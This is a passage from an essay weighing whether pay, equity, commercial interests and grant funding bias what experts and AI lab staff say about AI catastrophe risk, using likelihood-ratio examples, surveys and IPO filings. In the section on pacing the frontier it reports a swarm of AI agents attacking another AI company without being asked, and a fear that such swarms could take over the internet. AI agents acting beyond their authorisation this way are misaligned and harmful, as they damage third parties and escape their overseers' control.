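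The result is very different if the experts share a motive that affects either all of them or none. For example, all ten might own shares in the same company. Half the time, the share price leads them all to say "serious", and the other half they judge honestly. Ten honest experts would all say "serious" about 11 percent of the time if the risk was serious, and almost never if it wasn't. The probability that all ten warn of a serious risk is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107, or about 0.55, if the risk is serious, and about 0.5 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so unanimous warnings should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious from 10 percent to about 11 percent.

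Ten unanimous warnings are then weaker evidence than a single warning, which had a ratio of 1.5. Honest experts who are right four times out of five seldom all agree, so unanimity among the ten mostly suggests that the motive is at work. The reader's estimate of that probability should rise from 50 percent to about 99 percent.

Disagreement can therefore make a group more credible. If nine of the ten say "serious" and one says "not serious", the shared motive can't have been acting, so the reader can take all ten at their word, and the ratio rises to more than 65,000. Neither that ratio nor the 58 can be taken literally, because a real motive can sway some experts and not others, and experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes even if they have no stake. It is still reasonable to take open disagreement within a company or a movement as some evidence that its members aren't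 all just saying what suits them.

Agreement between people with different motives is more useful than agreement between people with the same one. Suppose one expert has a motive that makes him say "serious" half the time regardless of the evidence, another has a motive that makes him say "not serious" half the time, and both say "serious". Their warnings have likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 4, which multiply to 6, so a reader who started at 10 percent should move to 40 percent. Two warnings from experts who each have a separate motive to warn would move her only to 20 percent.

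The person who chose the experts may have a motive too. Ballantyne notes that a juror may discount an expert witness because a lawyer picked him to support her side, even if the juror has no reason to think the witness is biased. Suppose a campaigner can consult 20 independent experts and needs only one who will call a risk serious. Even if the risk isn't serious, he has about a 99 percent chance of finding one. That expert may be honest, but the audience learns almost nothing about the risk from hearing him.

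### What nobody has measured

All the probabilities in these examples are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding ones for AI catastrophe. Even the likelihood ratio of 4 for an unbiased expert is a guess. Estimating it would require a set of similar risks, some of which turned out to be serious, and a record of what experts with no stake said about them beforehand. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record.

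We also don't know how often a motive changes what someone says about AI risk, whether it determines the answer or raises the threshold, and how far people in the same company or field share that motive. Surveys can measure how many researchers are worried, but not how many would be worried if they had different jobs. So when ten experts agree, a reader has no good basis for choosing between a ratio of 58 and one of 1.1, even though that choice matters far more than the exact accuracy of each expert.

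Medicine provides a rough comparison. In the Cochrane review of drug and device studies, manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a product worked. If half of independent studies reported success, bias would produce this gap by turning 27 percent of the remaining results into successes. If an expert's motive likewise led him to call AI risk serious 27 percent of the time regardless of the evidence, his warning would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 and should raise a reader's probability that the risk is serious from 10 percent to about 19 percent.

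But if 70 percent of independent studies reported success, the motive would have to change 63 percent of the remaining results to produce the same gap, and the expert's warning should move the reader's estimate only to about 13 percent. Both calculations assume that the motive causes the whole gap, which may overstate its effect.

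## Do pay and equity change what AI company staff believe?

Frontier lab staff see evidence about AI that outsiders don't, but many also own part of a company whose value depends on how AI develops. In the motorcycle case, playing plaintiff or defendant for just an hour shifted people's private judgments, so a stake worth several million dollars probably has some effect too. It is much harder to say how large the effect is among lab staff.

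### How lab staff are paid

Lab staff receive equity as well as a cash salary, usually as stock options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a price agreed in advance, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share later. Both vest, meaning the employee gains ownership in stages, often over four years. Someone who leaves generally keeps what has vested and loses the rest. Many companies also make new staff wait before anything vests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI cut this wait from the industry-standard 12 months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December.

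The sums are unusual even for technology companies. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would have cost to exercise them, and about half of that had vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Divided evenly among Anthropic's 5,300 employees, that would be about $18.5 million each. The typical employee probably has much less, because people who joined early got more options at lower prices, and some of the options may belong to former staff.

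Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company buy shares from staff at a set price. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, lists three at OpenAI, which grew from $1.5 billion in November 2024 to about $7 billion in August 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to $852 billion. Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share. In November it went public at $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company will not go public in 2026.

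Anthropic's restricted stock units depended on both length of service and the company's stock-market launch going ahead, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Until November, staff who held them therefore had a direct financial reason not to want anything, including a public scare about AI, to delay the launch.

Employees could sell only 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 percent after the company next publishes results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must set the price and date of any sale well in advance. The timetable in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* runs beyond the results for the second quarter of 2027, so the share price will matter to many employees for a long time.

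Suppose Ines, the hypothetical lab researcher, works at Anthropic, which promised her 40,000 shares over four years. After two years, 20,000 have vested. The table shows what her shares would be worth before tax at the launch price of $83, and if a slowdown in AI development halved that price. "Stays" means she works for the remaining two years.

| What happens | Value of her shares | What she forgoes |
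|---|---|---|
| Stays, price holds | $3.32 million | Nothing |
| Leaves now, price holds | $1.66 million | $1.66 million |
| Stays, price halves | $1.66 million | $1.66 million |
| Leaves now, price halves | $0.83 million | $2.49 million |

A slowdown that halved the share price would cost her as much as resigning. If she resigned, she would still have a stake in the company and could lose $830,000 in a slowdown. The halving is only an assumption, and a slowdown that kept new competitors out might raise the share price.

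Her incentive to stay has also grown, even without a raise. The 10,000 shares that vest each year were worth about $259,000 at the April tender offer price and $830,000 at the launch price. If she had joined the company with doubts about its work, leaving over them would now cost her more than three times as much as it would have in the spring.

### Are people in the industry less worried?

The easiest version of the charge to test is that equity makes lab staff underestimate the danger. If it does, lab staff should be less worried than similar people elsewhere, their views should shift after they join or leave, and the views of people with more shares should shift further.

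In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, those working in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as the distortion hypothesis predicts. A team at University College London invited nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive to take the survey in June and July, and analysed 4,260 responses (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

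But when the team asked respondents what worried them most about AI, only about 3 percent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was similar in academia and industry.

Other answers in the survey only partly fit the idea that financial interest shapes beliefs. Hardly any company researchers named harm to the environment as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of those in universities and research organisations, which may be convenient for an industry that builds large data centres. But company researchers worried more than others about hype (7 percent against 4) and about jobs (9 percent against 7), and neither worry helps an employer sell AI. The question about training data is the most informative, because a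 requirement to get permission could cost AI companies a lot of money. Among company researchers, 43 percent thought that companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their work, only slightly fewer than the 47 percent of academics who thought so.

This is weak evidence about frontier labs. Seventy-seven percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The others, fewer than a thousand people, included government staff and employees of every kind of company, so probably very few came from the handful of labs where staff have made the largest fortunes. The numbers are also too small to rule out a modest difference. Even if company researchers had been a full percentage point (nearly a third) less likely to name existential risk as their main worry, the gap would probably not have been statistically significant. A person's main worry also doesn't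 show how likely she thinks each danger is. Someone could think extinction 10 percent likely and still worry more about misuse because she considers misuse almost certain.

Even a large survey of frontier lab staff could give the wrong impression of how equity affects their beliefs. Suppose the evidence inside a lab justifies a 20 percent estimate of catastrophe, equity lowers the staff's estimate to 15 percent, and outsiders who haven't seen the evidence estimate 10 percent. The staff would be more worried than the outsiders but still biased towards complacency.

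Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have different impressions of what their colleagues believe. In a reply to the essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI don't regard extinction from AI as a serious possibility. Samuel Marks had the opposite impression of senior staff at Anthropic. If both are right, equity can't be the main explanation for the difference, because both companies pay their staff in very valuable shares. It would more likely come from whom each company attracts and keeps.

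### Joining and leaving

Surveying each researcher once can't show whether a job changed anyone's mind, and repeated surveys of a whole company would not be enough either. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and more than four-fifths of its staff in September 2026 had joined since then. If average opinion changed over that period, hiring could easily explain it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation is the best-known recent departure. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to NDTV, Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left after four, so he gave up all of his. He kept his OpenAI shares but hasn't disclosed their number or value.

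At Stanford in November 2026, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied. "I agree, it's blood money." He accepted that giving it away might make him more credible, and said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. He also said he wasn't sure he had been right to resign, since he might have done more good by staying to work on safety. He said he might go back to a lab.

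Coxon still has a conflict of interest, but his OpenAI shares are a poor explanation for his warning, because he was calling for a slower race, which would probably make them less valuable. His case shows that someone can want the money and still say things that threaten it. It doesn't show whether equity had affected his beliefs earlier. His doubts about resigning don't show this either, because they are about where he would be most useful, not how dangerous AI is.

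Departures also change the average opinion of the people who remain. Leogao wrote that people at OpenAI who care a lot about AI risk often leave, largely because they become very stressed. Exit agreements that forbid criticism can also hide what former employees now think.

### Do larger holdings go with less worry?

Anthropic's filing gives only totals for the company's equity, so outsiders can't compare individual employees' holdings with their opinions. The closest thing to a test is Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Senior staff probably own more shares, so if owning shares reduced concern, he should have noticed concern falling with seniority. But senior staff also differ from junior staff in many other ways, so his impression is only weak evidence against such an effect.

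The prediction is also uncertain because a bigger holding isn't necessarily a stronger motive. Money matters less to people who already have plenty. A founder whose $1 billion stake halves can live as before, but a recent recruit whose $2 million stake halves may have to give up a house. Bias could therefore be largest among staff with mid-sized holdings or unvested shares.

Leogao guessed that many senior people at OpenAI are no longer driven by financial gain but by a desire to achieve something great in machine learning or help shape the future, and that the most capable people who mainly want money leave after a few years. Fortune reports that Altman has no equity in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000, so if shares were the main source of bias, he should be one of the least biased people there. Few of his critics would accept that, and they could point out that running the company gives him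 power and status that he would lose in a shutdown.

### Judging a model while owning the company

Drake Thomas's remark that he would burn his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival is easy to believe. Most people would rather be alive than rich, and he made it in September 2026, when a public scare could still have delayed Anthropic's launch. But nobody can offer him that trade. He is more likely to have to decide, for example, whether to support a three-month delay that might reduce the risk by 1 percent or not at all. Someone could sincerely be willing to give up everything for a real reduction in risk and still never recognize one, because owning shares makes him judge each proposal a little too harshly.

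Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI catastrophe, took a job at Anthropic that involves the character of its Claude models. A reader of his online announcement asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity, since he might lose a huge sum if he concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He thought it could bias safety evaluations, and that even someone with unbiased beliefs might choose what was best for shareholders over what was best for the world. He still decided to accept the equity for the time being, because the money would let him donate more and because he cared about security, helping his family and the freedom to choose later work. He said he might give up the shares if his role or his assessment changed. He also noted that refusing them would not remove every such pressure, since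 an employee may also fear losing his salary.

One of his colleagues doubted that equity had much effect on his own decisions. He had pledged half of his equity to charity, and he said he rarely thought about money when he argued inside the company for measures that would lose it business. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and research on the bias blind spot supports this. A record of the measures he argued for would be better evidence than his memory of his thoughts at the time.

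His other argument is stronger. Many of his colleagues plan to give their shares to causes he supports, so he would want Anthropic to prosper even if he owned nothing. Refusing equity would remove his personal gain but hardly any of this motive, and pledging it to charity wouldn't remove the motive at all. The co-founders' pledges, which Anthropic's filing describes as voluntary and revocable, don't remove it either.

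He also thought that friends, colleagues and even living in Berkeley or San Francisco distort people's views far more than shares do. He may be right, but this is a reason to suspect both influences, and AI lab staff are usually exposed to both.

### How sincere staff can make a reckless company

Even if every employee's judgment were sound, the company might still behave badly. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical lab that must choose between a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20 percent of its market share. For a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. It would take the gamble, because a 10 percent chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss than a certain 20 percent. The essay discusses how a company could make that choice even if almost everyone who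 works there would prefer the safer option.

Selective hiring is one way a lab's staff can end up with skewed beliefs about risk. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, and ten candidates estimate it at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24 percent, which averages to 10. If only those with estimates below 5 percent are willing to take the job, the lab's three hires will have an average estimate of about 2 percent, even though all three are sincere and none of them changed their mind. Leogao confirmed that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Anthropic's mission attracts such people, so selection doesn't skew beliefs in the same direction at every lab.

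Employees who object may also have little power. If one refuses to work on a dangerous project, the company can find someone else who will, so refusing makes sense mainly when others refuse too. The essay mentions firing dissenters as one way this can happen, but leogao thought people at OpenAI rarely lose their jobs for caring about extinction, and more often feel sidelined and choose to leave.

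Coxon thinks staff also put some pressure on the labs. At Stanford he argued that labs fear a mass exodus of staff, so they voice support for slowing down without acting on it. If he is right, employees who act together have some power, though so far it may have led to more statements of support than actual delay.

Dividing the work can also keep people from seeing a danger. If recognising it requires three facts and a different team knows each one, every team may honestly report that nothing is wrong. Leogao doubted that this explains much at OpenAI, where secrecy between teams has been uncommon in Leogao's experience, though teams in any large company tend not to talk to each other. The way managers reward work seemed more important. Safety research gets far more support if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current model, so researchers drift towards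 present problems and away from the danger of much more capable systems, even if nobody has decided that the larger danger doesn't matter.

Perhaps the most important belief is that a rival would do worse. Leogao said that people at OpenAI justify their work this way. Another reader of the essay found it worrying that staff at so many companies believe it. Only one lab can be the most careful, though several could be better than whichever company would replace them.

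Equity may have its greatest effect on whether employees believe their own lab lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an employee puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if her lab carries on. If she thinks it would be 12 percent without her lab, she has a good reason to stay, but if she thinks it would be 9 percent, she should want the lab to close. Nobody can observe what would happen without the lab, so her shares could easily bias that comparison without changing her estimate of the danger. To detect this, a survey would have to ask lab staff both how likely they think catastrophe is and how the risk would change if their own employer stopped.

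## Do commercial interests favour warning of AI catastrophe or playing it down?

Lab staff who own shares have a reason to want their company to prosper, but it is much less obvious whether warning that its technology could kill everyone helps it do so. Many critics think it does, and they give three different explanations: the warnings advertise a powerful product, distract the public from harm AI is already doing, or win rules that burden rivals. It is easy to mistake a refutation of one explanation for a refutation of all three.

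### How a warning could pay

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that warnings of catastrophe can work as advertising. Investors may conclude that a technology capable of destroying the world must be worth a lot. Frightening talk also gets a company cheap publicity and lets it pose as the safe alternative to its competitors. Ng thinks this can happen without anyone planning it. He has seen people start with mild statements, get attention and praise, become more alarmist, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. He admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. Ng has a financial interest too, since he runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

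The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that an essay about the existential risks of AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubled as a pitch to investors, who like to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history and that this company is the responsible one. The article notes that Amodei published the essay in January 2026, seventeen days before Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It also argues that his remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, are too modest for someone who really thinks civilisation could be in danger within a year or two. Similarly, in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

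The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) described a private funding round under way in early December, at a valuation of $300 billion. If this was the same round, the January essay may have helped raise the valuation, but it can't have started the negotiations. Coincidences are also likely when a company often issues warnings and often raises money. Suppose a company issues four major warnings a year, at least 30 days apart, and reaches four financial milestones on random days. The chance that at least one milestone falls within 30 days after a warning is 1 − (1 − 120/365)⁴, or about 80 percent.

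There is better evidence that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic sell its products. Semafor reports that Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. But a manager who wants a model that won't delete her files doesn't necessarily want to hear that later models might cause a catastrophe.

The distraction explanation assumes that public attention is limited. A company facing lawsuits over copied books or complaints about biased software might well prefer politicians to focus on superintelligence, which has no victims yet. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people are using vague talk of extinction to distract from more urgent problems.

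The third explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, applies it to three policies that Amodei supports. Amodei wants the government to be able to block powerful models that fail independent safety tests, but only rich companies could easily afford the tests. Complex safety rules would require staff that a ten-person start-up doesn't have. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are meant to hold back Chinese developers. Miller compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no one can sell a generic version.

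The chip limits fit Miller's argument poorly, because he thinks they have backfired by pushing China to build a chip industry. His point about open models, which anyone can download and run, is stronger. If the law kept the best of them off the market, many of their users would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation in 2023 against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta gave its models away and would have lost from restrictions on open ones.

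### Are people without a stake worried too?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three stories clearly false. One of his arguments is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those who work there. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and have both warned of catastrophe. Hinton is an imperfect example, since he worked at Google for ten years and left to speak freely. Alexander notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, now runs a $3 billion AI company.

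A later round of the AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers is more important evidence of what the field thinks than the views of three famous people. In December 2024 the group wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 percent. When the group pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent.

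Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier labs, because those labs now publish less. This makes the survey less representative of the whole field but more useful for this question. Alexander says that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so their worries can't easily be advertising for their employers.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, which was very similar. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. In some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences,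 and suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts gets some of its money from funders who worry about AI catastrophe.

AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. If people who thought the topic silly had been quitting, more should have done so when they reached it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed activists didn't produce the result. The evidence is weaker for 2024, because the response rate fell from 15 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, and a change in who replied could explain some of the rise in the median.

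The median was also a round number, 10 percent, and only just over half of the respondents answered that high or higher, so a slightly different sample could have had a lower median. Other answers depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The 10 percent figure is therefore a rough sign of concern rather than a measurement of the danger.

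But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate of that share. If only a quarter of the people who didn't reply would have given a figure of 10 percent or more, the overall share would be 0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 25, or about 28 percent. Thousands of researchers with no frontier lab to promote would still think the danger considerable.

This makes it hard to believe that companies invented the fear of AI catastrophe, but they may still be using it commercially. Similarly, a toothpaste company's warnings about tooth decay are advertisements, even though dentists with no stake in toothpaste give the same warnings.

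### Did the warnings come before the companies?

Alexander also argues that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings long before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a recorded discussion about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped rival organisations could be made to cooperate. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, an adviser Amodei hired that year proposed a coalition of labs, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

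Amodei held this opinion eight years before Anthropic existed, which is strong evidence that he didn't make up his fear for commercial reasons, but much weaker evidence about how he uses it now. A person can sincerely hold a belief for years, find that it impresses investors, and then repeat it more often or more dramatically. They may also come to favour whichever remedies suit their company. Ng's account of people becoming more alarmist when others reward them applies equally to people who were sincere at the start.

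Sam Altman's public statements have also become less alarming. In 2015, shortly before co-founding OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when OpenAI was famous and had a popular product, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. The evidence may have changed his mind, or pessimism may have become inconvenient. Either way, his warnings don't seem to have grown stronger as the company grew, contrary to what the advertising explanation would lead one to expect.

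In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely also argued that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, its richest executives should be spreading it. Most of them, with Elon Musk the main exception, played down the risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

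Lovely's evidence counts against an industry-wide plot, but a warning could still benefit one company while hurting others. Nvidia sells chips to every lab and gains when all of them train bigger models. A young lab with little revenue has to persuade investors that its future product will be extraordinary, and it may accept some public fear to do so. The interests of these groups also overlap. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside its stock-market launch.

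### Do stories about extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction explanation is the only one researchers have tested by experiment. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it does today, or praised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

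A company that hoped talk of extinction would make the public forget about biased software would apparently be disappointed. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. A person can easily worry about both problems, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. The results therefore don't settle whether warnings of extinction displace hearings, laws or research money for problems such as biased software.

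### Who gains from reassurance?

Investors in start-ups, chip makers and companies that release open models all have reasons to want the public calm. Strict rules could delay products, reduce demand for chips or make it illegal to give away a powerful model. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, hoped to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. That is a clear commercial motive for reassurance, though Zuckerberg may also have thought the warnings were wrong. Two years later he called fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid.

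Political spending shows how much these interests matter to those who hold them. Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns for light AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI would save the world, and that executives who called for regulation stood to profit from it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. On these figures, the side that wanted less regulation had about six times as much money.

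The replies to the charge against the labs also help to defend people who play the risk down. Researchers with no company to protect have similar doubts. Almost half of those in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or something similar below 10 percent. Some optimists, like Zuckerberg, were dismissive long before the current boom. So this opinion didn't originate with money either, but as with the warnings, money can affect how loudly people express it and which laws they try to stop.

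### What companies do when there is a bill

If companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that hurt their rivals, they should support such rules when someone proposes them. California's Senate Bill 1047 tested this in 2024. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, mainly for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's leaders had spent the previous year warning about extinction and calling for regulation in general.

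OpenAI may have cynically wanted to look responsible while delaying any binding law. That would be different from regulatory capture, in which a company seeks binding rules that favour it instead of trying to delay them.

Anthropic fits the capture explanation better. It asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder successor, Senate Bill 53, which became law. But that law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it mostly burdens Anthropic and its largest competitors. Miller's ten-person start-up would be exempt. In 2026 Miller was attacking a different policy, a government power to block models, which could be much harder on developers of open models. Anthropic's support for the California bills doesn't show that it would design that power fairly.

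### A call to slow down before a share sale

In September 2026, about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

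His plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

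A call to slow down would be more credible if it went against the speaker's interest, but Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It might even help their finances. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A lab that slowed down alone would lose customers, but if all the leading labs slowed down together, each could keep its market position and spend less on competing.

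The plan would also suit a company that is already ahead. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. That is reasonable, but Anthropic was also well behind OpenAI then and has since overtaken it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants restrictions on chips for China and protection against rivals copying models. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to keep a monopoly. Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call, so the plan is unlikely to be a scheme against either of them, but their support wouldn't reassure a smaller competitor.

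Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the labs exaggerate how much they need an agreement to slow down. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he says that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in the month of Amodei's essay. Irving's criticism is fair, but it doesn't prove that the labs are insincere. Someone who sincerely believes that a less careful rival would take the lead has a reason not to slow down alone, but so does someone who only wants the revenue.

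An offer to slow down if everyone else does is therefore poor evidence of motive, because an executive could make it out of either fear or greed. Acts that a company takes alone, at some risk or loss to itself, are better evidence. One example is letting in outside evaluators, who may find something embarrassing. Another is OpenAI's decision that September to hold back a new model after it did badly in safety tests, although the company also had legal and political reasons to avoid another incident like the Hugging Face one. It would also help to see whether Amodei still wanted a slowdown if Anthropic fell behind.

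Warnings also carry commercial risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the labs were panicking about public dislike of AI, and feared that both American parties would rush to slow or stop it before the November elections. Any advertising benefit has to be weighed against this risk. Investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first proposed, but we can't tell whether Amodei's warnings contributed, because the company's 12-fold revenue growth in 2025 is enough to explain their enthusiasm.

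### Why a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence

In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in the version filed publicly in October 2026, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Some readers took this as proof that Anthropic believes its own warnings, while others saw it as more marketing.

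The risk warnings in an IPO filing are weak evidence that commercial interests favour either warning of AI catastrophe or playing it down. American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose the main risks, and investors can sue over an important omission. Lawyers therefore include dangers that the executives may think remote. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies stock-market launches, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

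Anthropic listed a less common risk. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points out that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. But Amodei had been saying so in public for years, so leaving the warning out would have been legally reckless, whatever he privately thought. Suppose the lawyers would include the warning with probability 0.99 if the executives believed it and 0.9 if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a reader who was 50 percent sure that the executives were sincere should now be about 52 percent sure.

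The prospectus also contains a letter from the founders, which says they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. No law required them to write that, so it reveals more than a required disclosure would about how they want investors to see the company. But such a statement is easy to make, and spending on safety is harder to fake. An earlier draft of the prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic had said separately that in one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work.

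## How do grants, careers and status affect belief in the AI safety field?

The AI safety field outside the frontier labs has few products to sell, so it depends on donors, and one donor provides most of the money. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million in 2025, a little under three-quarters of the roughly $550 million from all the funders it covers. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy (until November 2025), mostly gives away the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving that do the most good.

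| Funder | Who is behind it | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
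| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy | $10 million | $20 million |
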